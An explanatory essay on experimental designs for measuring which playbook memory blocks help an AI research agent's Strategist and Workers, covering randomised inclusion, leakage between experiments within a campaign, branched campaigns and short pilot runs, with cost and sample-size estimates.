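A campaign calls its agents many times, and a program could randomly choose which playbook blocks to include in each call. AlphaLab's prompts always include the full playbook, so its log has no cases without a given entry to compare with. Random selection would create such cases. It could also reveal false warnings, because the Strategist might try what a warning discourages when that warning is left out.

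For Workers, a natural measure is whether the new code runs the first time. The program would choose the blocks once per experiment and keep them for all the model calls in that experiment. At the 38% failure rate of GPT-5.2's language-model campaign, one campaign of 50 experiments would measure a block's effect with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and eight campaigns would reduce it to about 5. Eight campaigns would cost $1,200 to $1,600 in model calls, but a laboratory may be planning to run them anyway. The test's main drawback is that some Workers would repeat known mistakes. Rules that protect the harness should stay in every prompt.

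With so few experiments, the program shouldn't choose blocks entirely at random. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) randomised which memories a question-answering system received, but fixed the number of times each one appeared. In the paper's example, each of 90 prompts has room for two of 32 memories. Independent draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five appearances, whereas the paper's method gives every memory five or six. In a 50-experiment campaign, a program could include each block in exactly 25 experiments.

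Behnam and Wang also found that a memory's measured value on past questions did not predict its value on new ones. The experiments in a campaign have more in common than unrelated questions do, but a block that helps Workers get their first networks running may still be useless by experiment 40.

Testing Workers would reveal little about entries such as "TCN is not competitive", because these mainly affect the Strategist's choices. The Strategist has about ten turns in a full campaign, so collecting 400 turns would take 40 campaigns and cost $6,000 to $8,000. The test should also count time saved early on, when Qin and colleagues found most of the benefit of experience.

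### Why experiments in one campaign aren't independent

The calculation of 4σ²/*n* assumes that the blocks chosen for one attempt don't affect the result of another, but in a campaign they do. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent's actions change the state its later steps start from.

Suppose the Worker on experiment 12 doesn't receive the warning about torch.compile. It loses several minutes to compilation and explains the problem in its debrief. After reading this, the Strategist tells later Workers to turn the feature off, including others whose prompts lack the warning. The block containing the warning now appears to make no difference, because the agents have relearned its content. Similarly, if one Worker uses a block to write a faster training script, another can copy the script without seeing the block. In a representative campaign, 22%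 of AlphaLab's tool calls read files, including the outputs and debriefs of other experiments.

This kind of leakage usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, and running more experiments in the same campaign doesn't remove it. A slow machine or a poor starting network is less of a problem if the blocks vary within the campaign, because it then affects experiments with and without the block alike. If a laboratory instead gives each of eight campaigns one fixed selection of blocks, it has eight independent results rather than 400.

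### Branches and cheap proxies

One way to prevent leakage is to copy the campaign partway through and give each copy a different memory. Li and colleagues did this near the middle of research runs on 32 tasks. One copy continued with everything the agent had learned. In the other, a new agent received the same program but no conversation, notes or code comments. They compared only the next version of the program each agent saved, because after that the new agent might rediscover what they had erased. Experience raised the average score of that version for six of seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the seventh, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it lowered the average by 0.013.

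*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a similar test with a third copy, which received a memory of the same length from another task. Success fell by 14.1 points with an empty memory and by 11.5 points with the other task's memory. Both studies changed the whole memory at once, but the same design would work for individual blocks.

In AlphaLab, a program could save the campaign's state after experiment 15, start several branches from it, give each a random half of the playbook's blocks, run one more experiment in each and then discard the branches. At $3 to $4 per experiment, 400 branches would cost $1,200 to $1,600 in model calls, plus 133 processor-hours for the twenty-minute training runs. The branches should start from perhaps 20 different points, because a block's value early in one campaign may not hold elsewhere. This test would still miss blocks that help only after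 several experiments.

Shorter experiments could further reduce the resources these tests need. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that runs a small pilot when its past experience isn't enough to decide whether a full experiment is worthwhile. On 25 machine-learning topics, the agent scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for AutoResearchClaw, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. It doesn't randomise its memory, but a team could use similar pilots to compare playbook blocks.

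The saving would be modest in AlphaLab's case, because twenty minutes on a rented processor costs about a dollar, less than the model calls needed to write and analyse the experiment. Using a cheaper model would save more, but the results might not apply to the model that will use the playbook. Li and colleagues found that GLM-5.2's lessons helped GLM-5.2 but not LongCat-2.0.

A short run can also reverse the effect of an entry. Compilation takes up a larger share of a 90-second run than of a 20-minute one, so "disable torch.compile" would look better than it is. Large networks would look worse because they would have little time to learn. So short runs are best for entries about software errors and data formats, because these problems cause the same failure however long training lasts. Entries about architecture or training speed need testing in at least a few full-length branches.
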